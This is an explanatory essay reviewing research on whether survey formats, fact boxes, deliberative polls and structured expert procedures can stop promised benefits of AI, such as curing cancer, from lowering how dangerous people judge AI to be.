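Someone telling people about both the benefits and risks of AI could ask about the two separately, give both sides or print a table of numbers. Some of these designs help people understand the facts or make better choices, but that doesn't show that they stop a promise of cures from making AI seem safer.

To test whether a new design keeps judgments of risk and benefit apart, researchers would need four groups. Two would see an ordinary presentation and two would see the new design, with only one group in each pair told about the promised benefit. Suppose mentioning the benefit lowers the average danger rating by 0.62 points in the ordinary presentation, as praise did in the replication of the Oregon experiment, but by only 0.2 points in the new one. The new design would then have removed about two-thirds of the effect.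 A design that only taught everyone more, or lowered everyone's rating equally, would leave the 0.62-point difference unchanged.

If ratings varied as much as they did in the replication, a trial would need about 940 people to reliably detect a design that removed the whole effect, and about 3,800 to detect one that removed half of it. Most of the relevant trials had other purposes and fewer groups, so their evidence is indirect.

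### Asking about risk and benefit separately

The simplest design is to ask each person about either risk or benefit. People often value things differently when they see them side by side, because a comparison makes a vague quality easier to judge. Skagerlund and colleagues wondered whether this explained the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. Someone who has just rated skydiving high in risk might feel they should rate it low in benefit.

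One study compared 187 Swedes who rated both risk and benefit with 195 who rated only risk and 193 who rated only benefit. The item-level correlation between risk and benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people did.

Each person in the separate groups rated either risks or benefits, so nobody could have adjusted a risk rating to match a benefit rating. Whatever produced the correlation was already present in people's opinions of cocaine and tea before they saw the questionnaire. Similarly, a person whom a pollster asks only about AI's dangers may have already heard that AI will cure cancer, and that claim can still influence her answer.

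The comparison was less strict than it sounds, though, because people who rated both risk and benefit finished one questionnaire before starting the other. Half of them rated the risk of all 64 activities before they reached the benefit questions, so their risk ratings were practically separate anyway. A stricter test would put the two questions about each activity, such as skydiving, next to each other.

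Average ratings can also hide distortions in individual ratings. Suppose one woman loves skydiving and rates it 7 for benefit and 3 for risk, while another hates it and rates it 1 for benefit and 7 for risk. If a researcher had asked them only about risk, both might have said 5. Answering both questions would then have distorted each woman's risk rating, but the average would still be 5. The within-person correlation would reveal such a distortion, but researchers can't calculate it for people who gave only one kind of rating.

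Skagerlund and colleagues also tested whether the average ratings in the two conditions were equivalent, but they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as too small to matter. Half a standard deviation is about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale if the ratings varied as much as those of the students in their second study. As a share of the scale, that is larger than the drop in perceived risk that praise caused in the replication.

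The experiment also gave participants no information about benefits. It shows that average ratings of risk and benefit remain inversely related when people are asked about each separately, but it doesn't show how hearing about a promised benefit affects those ratings. Separate questions are still useful because a single scale from "opportunity" to "risk" can't record the view of someone who expects both.

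### Giving both sides

The people in the Oregon experiment and its replication read about either the benefits or the dangers, but not both. A fairer text would describe both, and people who had just read about the dangers might have less need to guess at them from the benefits.

Efendic and colleagues collected data that might show whether presenting risks and benefits together helps people judge them separately. Besides the 776 Britons they analyzed, 192 others read information about both. The researchers dropped this group because they couldn't use it to test the inverse relation, which was reasonable in a replication.

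About 194 Britons read only that the risks were high. If the dropped group read the same texts about danger together with praise for the benefits, any difference between the two groups' risk ratings would be due to the praise. Ratings about 0.6 points lower in the group that read the praise would mean that giving both sides doesn't help, while a difference near zero would suggest that it does. Comparing groups of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 points for one technology, and a smaller one for all three together. Efendic and colleagues say they posted all their data online, so anyone can make this comparison if the files include the dropped group.

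A better-known experiment gave people balanced information about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. In surveys, the few Americans who knew much about it mostly favored it, so some researchers expected that information would lead others to favor it too. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) gave about 1,500 Americans only a short definition. They gave about 350 others the same definition with a paragraph on benefits, such as new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on risks, such as harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices.

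Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a 4-point scale with higher numbers favoring the benefits. The balanced information barely changed the average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But people with different worldviews reacted to it differently.

| Worldview | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 |
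| Individualist and hierarchical | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Communitarian and egalitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Braman and colleagues explain this by what the information seems to justify. Individualists like free markets, so they tend to dismiss dangers that would justify restricting business. People who see business as selfish or as a source of inequality tend to take those dangers seriously.

The division was small. In the last two rows, the individualists went from 0.08 points below the communitarians to 0.24 above them, on a scale whose ends are only three points apart. A quarter of that shift closed the initial 0.08-point gap, which was in the opposite direction from the one the theory would predict. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the expected direction.

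The division isn't necessarily a mistake, because whether risks outweigh benefits depends partly on values. Someone who cares a lot about privacy should become less favorable toward the technology after reading about invisible monitoring devices, and someone who cares more about cheap energy may reasonably become more favorable.

The experiment suggests that two people could read the same balanced article about AI and disagree more afterward. It can't show whether balanced information keeps benefits from affecting how much danger people see, because it measured risk and benefit with a single question and no one read about the benefits alone.

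### Tables of outcomes

Medicine has the most experience with putting benefits and harms on one page. The physicians Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report in *The Drug Facts Box* that only 13% of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any figures for how well the drug worked. The figures that did appear could mislead. An advertisement for Lipitor said the drug cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", which meant a drop from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years.

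One format is a one-page table that lists what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. An example is the table for Abilify, for adults whose depression persists on another antidepressant. With Abilify, an additional 11% of patients improved substantially, but an additional 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still.

The column for people who didn't take the drug matters because some people get headaches without it. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested drug facts boxes and other formats, and found that laypeople understand side effects better with these leaflets than with the standard one.

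In a trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with drug facts boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. But a person who confuses a drug's benefits with its safety can still choose the better drug if it is also the one she likes more. Schwartz and Woloshin disclose that they own shares in Informulary, a company they founded, so independent trials are valuable.

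*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) reports an experiment on fact boxes, which show a treatment's benefits and harms in a table. Every earlier experiment they found had reported better outcomes with the boxes, but most hadn't compared a box with a text containing the same facts. Brick and colleagues did, with 2,305 people in Britain, using information about antibiotics for ear infections and the flu vaccine. With the information in front of them, people who saw a table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who saw a text. Six weeks later, the scores from memory were 29.8% and 27.7%, so both groups had lost most of the knowledge and the tables had lost most of their advantage.

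The table didn't change how much people trusted the information or whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative. The trial is good evidence that tables improve understanding, but Brick and colleagues did not ask how dangerous the treatment seemed, so their results don't show whether a treatment's benefits affect that judgment.

In an experiment on an imaginary disease, dysomeria, even people who had understood a table of benefits and side effects judged the vaccine less risky when it worked better. Much of the influence of benefits on perceived risk therefore remained despite the table. The table may still have reduced that influence compared with text, but the experiment had no text version for comparison.

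This is perhaps unsurprising, because these tables were designed for a different purpose. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, argues that patients, like regulators, need to see benefits next to harms because they have to weigh one against the other. A layout that makes weighing easier might even encourage people to form one overall verdict.

The European Medicines Agency also uses an *effects table*, which lists a drug's favorable and unfavorable effects in separate rows and has a column for how uncertain the evidence is. That column would be useful for AI, since nobody can run a controlled trial of superintelligence. But specialists write effects tables for other specialists, and regulators' use of them doesn't show that the tables keep a drug's benefits from affecting how people judge its harms.

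### Asking for the probability of a named outcome

People are less able to answer with their overall opinion of AI when asked "What is the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050?" than when asked "How risky is AI?" With the first question, they also all judge the same outcome.

The best evidence for this design is the German experiment in which a chart led people to rate the AstraZeneca vaccine as less risky but barely changed how likely they thought blood clots were.

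*Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* describes an experiment that also separated likelihood from severity. Some people saw a video explaining how a drug worked, others saw a patient's testimonial, and a control group saw neither. These are the average ratings of the risk of a drug for acid reflux:

| Rating | Explanation | Testimonial | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
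| How likely harm is | 34.4 | 30.7 | 36.1 |
| How serious it would be | 3.52 | 3.70 | 3.93 |

People took the harm less seriously after the explanation, and judging from the published standard errors, that difference is hard to explain by chance. The small difference in estimated likelihood could easily be chance. So a promotional video may make a harm seem less serious without changing how likely people think it is. The testimonial is less encouraging, because the likelihood rating was about five points lower after it, which could be chance or a real effect. For a high blood pressure drug, neither video made a clear difference to either rating.

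Asking people to give the risk as a number would solve the problem if they only misunderstand the word "risky". But it would do little if good feelings change what people believe, as Johnson and Tversky's news reports did, because people would give a lower estimate.

Small probabilities are also hard to express. People who have no idea sometimes say 50%, and many have little sense of the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which is enormous when the outcome is extinction. Asking how many out of 10,000 possible futures end in catastrophe might help, but people misread such formats too. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, about 8% of those who left comments wrote about sample size, and many of them thought "out of 100" meant that researchers had studied only 100 patients.

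### Prompts to stop and think

In King and Slovic's experiment, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit was about half as strong among people who listed and ranked the risks and benefits of new products before rating them. But no one in the experiment heard a new claim about benefits, so we don't know whether listing and ranking would also make people less easily reassured by one.

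A different kind of prompt has people consider the opposite. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of capital punishment judge studies of whether it deters murder. People were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favored the other side, but not when simply told to be fair.

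For AI, the equivalent question would be "Would companies promise the same cures if AI were going to end in catastrophe?" This puts one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio into ordinary language. Anyone who answers "probably" has recognized, without arithmetic, that the promise is weak evidence of safety.

A more direct prompt would be "Does this benefit make a catastrophe less likely, and if so, how?" But the question hints at the answer, so people might leave their danger rating unchanged because they have guessed what the researcher wants, then go back to treating benefits as evidence of safety the next day.

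Some benefits do reduce danger, so the prompt should not lead people to ignore all good news. An experiment could check this by telling some people that AI will cure cancer and others that AI will detect engineered viruses before they spread. If the prompt works well, the first group would not conclude that a catastrophe is less likely, but the second group could still lower their estimate of the danger from engineered viruses.

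People who fear AI need the reverse prompt, "Does this danger make the cure less likely to work?" Sometimes it does, because a catastrophe that comes early enough would prevent the cure. These people may need prompting more than optimists do, since in the replication warnings lowered perceived benefit more than praise lowered perceived risk. All of these prompts will probably help less outside a laboratory, because people scrolling through headlines are pressed for time and rarely stop to make lists.

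### Ranking the designs

This ranking is based on how well the evidence supports the claim that a design keeps benefits from lowering how dangerous people judge something to be. Tables would come first if the aim were to help people understand the facts.

| Rank | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking for the probability of a named outcome | A chart lowered a vaccine's risk rating but not the rated likelihood of blood clots |
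| 2 | Listing risks and benefits first | The correlation was about half as strong, but nobody heard a promise |
| 3 | Considering the opposite | It reduced bias about capital punishment, a very different subject |
| 4 | Giving both sides in a text | The nanotechnology experiment can't tell, and the dropped British group might |
| 5 | Tables of outcomes | Effectiveness still lowered a vaccine's perceived risk |
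| 6 | Asking about risk and benefit separately | The item-level correlation hardly changed |

The evidence for the first design is still limited. It comes mainly from one experiment, whose chart showed risks as well as benefits, and the drug videos add little. The bottom two places in the ranking are also provisional, because a table might work better than a text, and separate questions might help individuals in ways that don't show up in averages.

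### Rewriting a claim about AI

The following untested proposal for a layout combines a table with a question about probability. Here, a person who claims "AI will cure cancer, so the doomsayers are wrong" has to fill in three entries.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | How much good AI would do if nothing goes badly wrong | Ending cancer deaths ten years sooner, which saves 100 million lives |
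| Probability of catastrophe | The chance that AI kills everyone by a stated year, with reasons | 0.5% by 2050, because developers will keep control of it |
| Acceptable risk | The highest chance worth running for that benefit | 1.25%, which is 100 million divided by eight billion |

The figure for acceptable risk uses the same crude assumptions as the cancer calculation at the beginning, including that a ten-year delay would remove all the danger. The original claim states only the benefit and gives no reason to think the probability of danger is low.

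If someone else agrees on the benefit and the acceptable risk but puts the probability at 10%, the two people can see that they disagree only about the probability. If a physician then convinces them both that AI will prevent only half of those deaths, the benefit falls to 50 million lives and the acceptable risk to about 0.6%, but their probability estimates should stay at 0.5% and 10%.

The layout also works against the opposite error. Someone who believes that "AI could kill everyone, so it will never cure cancer" has to say how much good AI would do if nothing went badly wrong. Their fear of extinction then affects their estimate of how likely disaster is without also lowering their estimate of the benefit.

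Adding a paragraph of explanation to each entry could make the entries harder to understand. In *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) gave 1,119 Americans with rheumatoid arthritis and related conditions a leaflet for a fictitious drug. Adding descriptions of the warnings and side effects made people understand the side effects less well.

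The table lists the benefit and the danger separately, but the benefit could still affect people's judgment of the danger, as in the dysomeria experiment. It might help to have readers write down their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe before they see the benefit, then let them revise it. Anyone who lowered their estimate from 10% to 5% after reading about a cure for cancer would have to write down what they had learned from it about the chance of a catastrophe.

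## Deliberation and expert procedures

Someone who reads alone that AI will cure cancer has nobody to ask whether that makes AI any less dangerous. In a discussion, another participant might raise the question. But a group that has to agree on recommendations may also settle on one verdict about AI and fit its other judgments to it, so discussion could lead people to link AI's benefits and its safety more closely.

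Researchers use *deliberative polls* to study how discussion affects people's opinions. They survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group usually answers the surveys without taking part. *Citizens' assemblies* are typically smaller, last longer and end with recommendations, and they often have no control group.

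A control group shows whether opinions would have changed anyway, but it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading, because the participants did both and the controls did neither. Separating them would require another group that read the briefing materials without discussing them. No poll or assembly on AI seems to have published such a comparison.

### Polls and assemblies on AI

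The largest recent American poll with a control group took place in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. A person's conclusions about software that screens tenants have little to do with whether superintelligence would kill them.

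A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and other companies. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's center on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports that they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve each action first. It is sensible to be reassured by an approval step, since it can reduce the danger.

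Older polls with control groups found that people came to like AI more. In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held one on AI in public services, and participants became more willing to let AI help with decisions after learning about specific cases (summarized in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants in a Meta forum on generative AI viewed the technology's impact more positively afterward. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a Meta forum in which participants received a list of drawbacks and benefits, and about 1,000 other people served as controls. But these polls measured overall opinions of AI, so they don't show whether people saw more benefit, less danger or both.

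The Swiss assembly of November 2025 has the same problem, although the earlier survey asked about hopes and fears separately. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered the survey, and 177 of them were free for four days. The organizers drew 40 people from those 177, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics.

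In the survey, 56% thought AI would significantly improve health care and 63% were very or extremely concerned that it might become too powerful or uncontrollable, so at least 19% held both views. After four days of talks and workshops, 39 participants filled in an exit survey and on average reported a more favorable perception of AI. There was no control group, and the main expert speaker came from the center that organized the event, though participants rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11.

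Although they liked AI more, the Swiss participants asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide things by themselves, and summed up their view as "good servant, bad master." Yet none of their 20 proposals deals directly with losing control of AI. They cover matters such as retraining workers, labeling human-made art and fighting cybercrime. An Irish jury of 24 people on AI in health care likewise called AI a "defining opportunity" and demanded strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). However, a group's report can include both views even if half its members hold the first and half the second.

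### The Belgian panel

*Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne* (Missions Publiques and partners, 2024) describes a slightly earlier assembly, in which 60 Belgians spent three weekends in Brussels discussing AI. They filled in the same questionnaire on perceived benefit and worry at the beginning and the end, with 5 meaning full agreement.

| Statement | Before | After |
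|---|---|---|
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI can offer the country new economic opportunities | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Worry fell by 0.7 points while perceived usefulness hardly changed, so participants probably didn't become less worried because they came to see AI as more useful. However, usefulness ratings may have started too close to the top of the scale to show an increase. Trust rose by 1.2 points, which fits the idea that people judge danger partly by whether they trust what they are dealing with. It would fit equally well if three weekends among friendly experts had made participants feel better about AI in general. The panel had no control group to help distinguish between these explanations, and Missions Publiques warns against generalizing the figures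 beyond the 60 participants.

The Belgian figures also can't show whether the link between benefit and worry changed. For the average to round to 5.0, at most three of the 60 people can have rated usefulness below the top score. A correlation needs differences between people, and these ratings had almost none. A question about *how much* good people expected, on a scale with more room at the top, would have worked better.

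No poll or assembly on AI seems to have reported this correlation before and after deliberation. But with a sample as large as the American poll's national one, researchers could reliably detect the difference between a correlation of −0.50 among the controls and a weaker one of about −0.28 among the participants.

The answer would still be hard to interpret, because discussion can strengthen a correlation without confusing anyone. People who have thought about a subject answer less randomly, and random answers pull correlations toward zero:

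observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of risk ratings × reliability of benefit ratings)

If the true correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk is −0.50 and the reliability of both measures rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the observed correlation goes from −0.25 to −0.40, even though people's hopes affect their fears no more than before. A better study would compare four groups, varying whether people discuss the material or only read it, and whether the material promises a cure. It would need more participants than a study without discussion, because people who talk together influence each other and aren't fully independent cases.

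Averages can also hide large changes in who agrees with whom. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of two large deliberative polls, found that discussion reshuffled these patterns of agreement on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. It links the changes to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. This is mildly encouraging, because the argument that a cure doesn't make the AI safe is well reasoned, though someone in the group has to make it.

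### An evening at Harvard

Most of these events were about everyday uses of AI, but one at Harvard on March 11, 2026 was about catastrophe, and opinion there moved the other way. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

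In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the middle of its range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterward, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

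People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The people who had heard only a little also became much more confident. Kestin and Soares regard this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could raise confidence whether or not he was right.

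This audience was very different from the general public. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived thinking the chance of catastrophe was about 50%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to please the speaker, who is also a co-author of the study. Attendees got both the talk and the two-sided conversation, so we can't tell whether the conversation added anything to what they would have got from reading the book at home.

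Nobody asked the audience how much good they expected from AI, which is the bigger gap for the question of benefits and danger. The evening may have made them gloomier about cures for no good reason, as warnings about nuclear waste made people gloomier about electricity. One more question in each survey would have tested that. The event does suggest how a moderator could help. Kestin and Soares give the example of a counterargument that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Right or wrong, that argument is about the danger. When someone responds to a danger by saying AI will bring cures, a moderator can insist on an argument about the danger instead.

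### Assessing a risk before deciding what to do

Regulators of toxic chemicals made this a rule long ago. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished *risk assessment*, which is finding out how dangerous something is, from *risk management*, which is deciding what to do about it.

A chemical risk assessment has four steps. For a solvent, scientists first ask whether it can cause cancer, then how much the chance of cancer rises with the dose, and then how much of it people breathe or swallow. Finally, they combine the answers to estimate how many people it will harm, and say how uncertain the estimate is. An official considers the solvent's low price and the industry that depends on it only afterward, when deciding whether to ban it. So the procedure, at least on paper, forbids treating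 the solvent's benefits as evidence that it is safe.

The 1983 report recommended that agencies keep the two jobs distinct in their thinking and their documents, but not that they move assessors to a separate agency. It also acknowledged that assessors have to make choices that science can't settle, such as whether a benign tumor in a rat should count as evidence of cancer, and it recommended that agencies write general guidelines for such choices. An assessor who has to follow a guideline written years earlier can't quietly relax the standard for a useful chemical.

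Later critics thought the line was harder to draw. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies in which pathologists examined the same slides of livers from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed. Douglas argued that how much evidence to demand depends on which mistake is worse, so assessors have to make value judgments during the assessment itself. If she is right, benefits can legitimately affect an assessment. Someone who thinks a needless delay to AI would lead to millions of deaths has a reason to want stronger evidence before calling a model dangerous. But they would still be wrong to report the lack of that evidence as a low probability of harm.

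The National Research Council also revised its own advice. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people affected should help decide from the start which harms to study, since an assessment can be accurate but address the wrong question. *Science and Decisions* (2009) criticized some assessments for taking more than ten years and recommended starting with the options open to the regulator. Both reports still held that officials shouldn't pressure scientists to produce a convenient number.

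AI companies don't observe this division very well. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026) object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. A threshold states how much risk is acceptable, so in the 1983 terminology the companies would be doing risk management for everybody else. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to set the pace. Such an assembly could decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable without having to estimate that chance. This is more reasonable to ask of randomly chosen people, though they would still bring their feelings about AI to the decision.

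### Scoring the parts before the whole

The 1983 scheme keeps questions apart by dividing the work into stages. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholars Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed something similar for any large decision in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). In their Mediating Assessments Protocol, the decision makers list in advance the few things the decision depends on. People then score each one from the evidence, as independently of the others as possible, and nobody gives an overall opinion until all the scoring is finished.

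For a government deciding whether to allow the release of a new AI model, the list might include its value to medicine, the chance that criminals misuse it, the chance that it escapes control and the losses from waiting a year. One team would score its medical value and a different team the chance of escape. The officials would discuss each score separately before arguing about the release, at which point they could use their intuition. Scoring the items before reaching a verdict should help if people bend their beliefs to fit a verdict.

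The protocol is meant to prevent the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of something influences the ratings of its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated far more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could. The affect heuristic is a similar effect on judgments of risk and benefit.

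In an experiment by John Malouff and colleagues (2013), 159 university teachers and teaching assistants graded a student's talk and then the same student's written work. The written work was identical for everyone, but graders who had watched a good talk gave it higher marks than graders who had watched a poor one. A grader who never saw the talk couldn't be influenced by it, which is the best argument for having a different person grade each component of an assessment.

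Separating the scores may help even when one person does all the scoring. Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he used to grade each student's exam essays one after another. When he switched to grading everyone's first essay before anyone's second, without looking at the earlier marks, a student's marks differed much more often. This is one professor's experience, not an experiment, but the earlier consistency evidently came partly from how he graded.

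There is more evidence that structured judgments are accurate, though it is less specific to halos. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between interview scores and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews usually score each quality separately, but they also ask every candidate the same questions, which might be why they predict performance better. Employers can also eventually check their scores against how well people did the job, whereas there are no past superintelligences to check scores against.

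One result from the rating studies suggests that the protocol may help less than hoped. Skagerlund and colleagues found that the item-level correlation between risk and benefit ratings was just as strong when different people rated each. Using different scorers removes the effect of one person's private impression but not of an impression they all share, and experts on AI have all heard the same promises and warnings. To limit that shared impression, an agency could give the team judging the danger a technical file that leaves out what the model is for. This would work better for some dangers than others, because anyone judging whether a model can design a poison would want to know that it designs drugs.

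### A panel of 272 experts

The *Delphi method* is an older way of getting judgments from a group without letting its most senior member decide the answer. Experts reply anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, the experts judged only those they knew about.

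For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This separates how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is. The averages for three of the risks show what a single rating would have hidden:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
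|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The estimated chance of a catastrophe is nearly nine percentage points higher for the first of these than for the last, although the margins of error overlap slightly. On a five-point scale, they look equally dangerous.

The experts did this twice, once supposing that governments and companies add no new safeguards and once supposing that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI that pursues the wrong goals fell from about 17% in the first scenario to 9% in the second. Asking twice is useful because two people who seem to disagree about the danger may only disagree about how hard others will try to prevent it. But the second scenario was deliberately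 vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different safeguards.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new safeguards, and gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with them. These figures may be too high. People who divide points among boxes tend to spread them too evenly, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. An expert who dislikes AI in general might also score all 24 risks a little higher, a halo effect that the procedure does not prevent. Catastrophic harm here also includes events short of extinction, on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage.

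The panel didn't rate benefits, so its results can't show whether the procedure weakens the influence of benefits on judgments of danger. Saeri and colleagues say they ranked the risks by perceived danger, not by weighing costs against benefits. Yet they also say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they call for urgent action. That chance may be intolerable, but whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the benefits, which the panel didn't rate.
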